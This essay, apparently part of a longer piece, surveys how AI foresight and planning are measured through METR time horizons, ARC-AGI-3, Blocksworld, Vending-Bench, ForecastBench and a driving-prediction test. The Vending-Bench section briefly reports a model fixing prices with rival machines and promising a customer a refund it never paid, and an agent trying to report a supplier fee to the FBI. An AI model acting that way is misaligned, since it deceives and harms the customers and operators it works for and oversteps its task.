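METR measures AI ability in units of human working time. A model's *task time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR gets these figures:

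1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × d))

Here d is how many times a task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. It is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope, s, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

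Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a figure invented for this example. A 15-minute task is two doublings short of the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. Its chance on a 4-hour task is 23%. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, so a model with a one-hour horizon would still fail about a fifth of tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about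 every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The trend is more certain than the exact lengths. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours.

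The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

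This measure suits the definition of intelligence as success at goals, but it covers a narrow range of environments, mostly software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were some 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no evaluation designed by a model to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

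Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A system can evidently do well on long, well-defined tasks with checkable answers and still struggle with ordinary office work.

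### Long tasks that need little foresight

A model can have a 27-hour horizon without planning 27 hours ahead. Suppose an agent has to convert 300 files to a newer version of a programming language. It can convert one file, run the tests, fix whatever broke and move on to the next. A person might need a week to do this, but neither the person nor the agent has to think beyond the current file.

Checking its work can greatly lengthen an agent's horizon, even if the agent looks no further ahead. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of success falls to half after 69 steps. If it also catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its chance of success stays above half for 692 steps, a horizon ten times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version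 of METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

Checking helps less when a mistake shows up late or can't be undone. Kirsh thought reacting to present cues would fail in the same cases. An engineer may choose a way of storing customer records that passes every test, then find a year later that the system can't handle a million customers. Some of METR's tasks may involve choices like this, but a time horizon doesn't distinguish them from the 300 files. Testers could learn more by comparing tasks of equal length, some that let the agent check its progress and some that reveal mistakes only at the end.

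Short tasks can also require a lot of foresight. A chess puzzle that takes a grandmaster two minutes may depend on a sacrifice whose benefit comes eight moves later, but it would count as a two-minute task.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a more direct test of foresight. It puts an agent into a small turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent must explore, build a model that predicts what will happen, work out which future states to aim for, and plan how to reach them, correcting the plan along the way. For example, an agent might find that one key turns a wheel, notice that levels end when two colours line up, and work out which turns will line them up. The games assume only basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, and people can solve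 all of them.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with a *provider adapter*. Under the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse previous work. These two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap was also large when both runs used the "high" setting, where Astra scored 54.8% without the adapter and 99.9% with it.

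Later models show similar gaps, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it retained its reasoning and worked from condensed histories.

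The adapter doesn't change the model, so a low score under the standard setup can't simply mean that the model is unable to look ahead. The standard score measures both foresight and skill at keeping useful notes, because a ten-move plan is of little use to a player who forgets it after the first move.

Two other findings are better evidence of foresight. First, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be difficult by trial and error. Second, under the standard setup, the test cost less when the model reasoned more, because it solved games in fewer moves. It scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. One would expect this if thinking were replacing experiments, as in Craik's account of small-scale models.

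Second, ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. In one game, it recorded which way a hub was facing, the lengths of several mechanisms and which controls changed them. Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he sees this as vindication. But he says it is unclear how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

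ARC Prize warns against treating success on the test as proof of AGI, and the AGI Society repeats the warning. This fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, because a collection of small games samples very few skills. The test fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning better than it fits one based on foresight alone, because an excellent planner would still score badly if it explored carelessly or misjudged the goal.

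### Planning puzzles

Older planning tests state all the rules, so the AI doesn't need to explore. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The hand has to put A on the table before it can lift B, so the first step takes apart the existing stack. A program can check whether a plan works, so the results are easy to score.

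Early language models did badly. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that GPT-4 solved only about a third of the Blocksworld problems they gave it. When the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4 solved almost none. It had apparently relied more on familiar wording than on working out what each move would do. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the reworded ones.

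In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known program that plans by search. Disguising the names in the problems still made GPT-5 solve fewer, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models. It made no difference to LAMA, which doesn't use the words' meanings. The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 also help address the worry that models rely on familiar wording, since its games have no written rules for a model to recognise.

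Some planning puzzles test the ability to carry out a long series of moves more than the ability to plan. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi once it had enough discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023. But a player needs no foresight if they know to move the smallest disc one peg along in the same direction on every other turn, and to make the only legal move with a different disc in between. Critics replied that some models had stopped because the full list of moves was too long to write out, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

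These tests come closest to the definition of intelligence as planning, although LAMA, like Stockfish, can do nothing outside its own field.

### Running a simulated business

People making real plans have to allow for delays, changing conditions and other people. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each job is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them all for months of simulated time. Its score is the value of its money and stock at the end.

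Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. Its worst run finished below the initial $500. Agents typically went wrong by assuming an order had arrived before it had, then failing to recover. In one run, an agent decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI. The breakdowns generally didn't coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so running out of space doesn't explain them.

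A second version of the test simulates a full year. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

A fixed rule can handle much of the stock ordering that appears to require foresight. If the machine sells 20 cans a day and deliveries take five days, the agent can reorder whenever 100 cans remain. Like the robot that returns to its charger when its battery falls to 20%, the agent is then following a rule that somebody worked out in advance. The rule fails when demand changes, as it does in Vending-Bench with the weather and the season. An owner who expects a hot July will order more in June.

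The test measures success at a goal, making a profit, so it fits the definition of intelligence as steering. It combines foresight with bargaining, bookkeeping and persistence, and a low score could reflect a lack of any of these. A model can also score well without good judgement. Opus 4.6 raised its profit partly by fixing prices with rival machines and by promising a customer a refund that it never paid. These tactics took some anticipation of how others would behave, but few owners would want an employee to use them.

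### Forecasting real events

Forecasting contests test prediction without action. Forecasters give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March. Models therefore can't have read the answers during training. A common measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

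The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. The best models were already more accurate than the public. If the trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of uncertainty from December 2025 to January 2028.

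Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus had similar results. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters still clearly outperformed AI systems. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in one of the site's open tournaments.

Scores from forecasting contests fit the definition of intelligence as accurate prediction, and they share its weakness, because contestants never have to decide anything. Most of the questions are about events that the forecaster can't influence. Planning requires predicting what would follow from each of several possible actions. Contests rarely include such questions, because only one of the actions will happen and the forecasts for the others can't be scored.

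### Foresight from a car's camera

In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a way to score some of these what-if questions. They define "foresight intelligence" as the ability to anticipate and reason about complicated futures, and test it with FSU-QA, a set of questions about driving. A model sees seven still frames from three seconds of a car's front-camera video, along with the car's recent path. It then answers multiple-choice questions about the future, up to 12 seconds ahead.

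The easier questions are about what will happen, such as whether the car will turn or a pedestrian will cross. The hardest are *counterfactual*, about something the real driver didn't do, such as what would probably happen if the car made a steady left turn over the next three seconds. Because the recordings include the positions of lanes and other road users, a program can work out whether the imagined turn would end in a collision. Experts checked 150 of these answers and agreed with 89%.

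The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Will the car turn? | What would happen if…? | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 20.8 | 48.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.0 | 24.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90.2 | 10.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5 | 5.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on FSU-QA | 92.3 | 50.2 | 59.6 |

GPT-5 had the highest total of the 13 models without special training, but it answered only about a fifth of the counterfactual questions correctly. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters had the same total. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

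After training on 18,000 similar questions, a model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-5 by 11 points on FSU-QA. Because the same templates and rules produced the training and test questions, the model may have learned how these questions work rather than more about the consequences of driving decisions. Gong and colleagues tested it only on different scenes from the same collection and leave other collections for later work. Until it does well on another collection, its score is better evidence of skill at FSU-QA than of foresight.

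Gong and colleagues also gave the models a video of the next few seconds as predicted by a separate world model. This generally improved their answers, while video predicted for a different scene made them worse. The models could therefore use a forecast they were given, so part of their difficulty was producing one.

FSU-QA tests prediction of the kind a planner needs, but the model never drives.

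### Whether the scores rise and fall together

If foresight were the core of intelligence, models with better foresight should also perform better in general. Published comparisons give this some support. The first ForecastBench study compared models' Brier scores, a measure of forecasting error, with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about −0.7, so models with higher ratings tended to make smaller errors, and the ratings accounted for roughly half of the variation in Brier scores.

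But newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose two abilities are unrelated, and developers improve both by ten points a year. Each new model will then beat every older one on both, and their scores on the two abilities will be perfectly correlated. A convincing study would compare models released at about the same time, or adjust for release date as Ivanov did when comparing perplexity with general ability.

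The FSU-QA scores avoid some of this problem because they come from a single test of models released within about a year of one another. They don't support the idea of one underlying skill of foresight. Among the 13 models without special training, those that did better on whether the car would turn tended to do worse on the counterfactual questions (a correlation of −0.58). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.86 to almost zero. A model may also score well on the turning questions by always giving the most common answer. Five models scored exactly 14.43% on another task, which suggests that they gave one answer nearly every time.

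Abilities can also improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, in which models have no access to outside tools. Reinforcement learning works well in those two fields because developers can easily check the answers. If models are getting better at the long tasks in METR's tests for the same reason, those results and mathematics scores need not be rising together because of any shared foresight.

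A system can be strong at foresight but weak in general. LAMA plans better than most people but can't hold a conversation, and the small Qwen model beats GPT-5 at questions about driving without being a better model overall. Conversely, GPT-4 could pass professional exams in 2023 but failed at disguised block puzzles that a patient child could solve. That gap has since narrowed a great deal. This fits the idea that a broadly capable system eventually needs to plan, but training models on more planning problems would also have narrowed the gap.

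Two of the best systems, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general ability but differ on individual tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. Fable also leads by 11 points on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard setup, but Astra scored 100% when it could keep its earlier reasoning.
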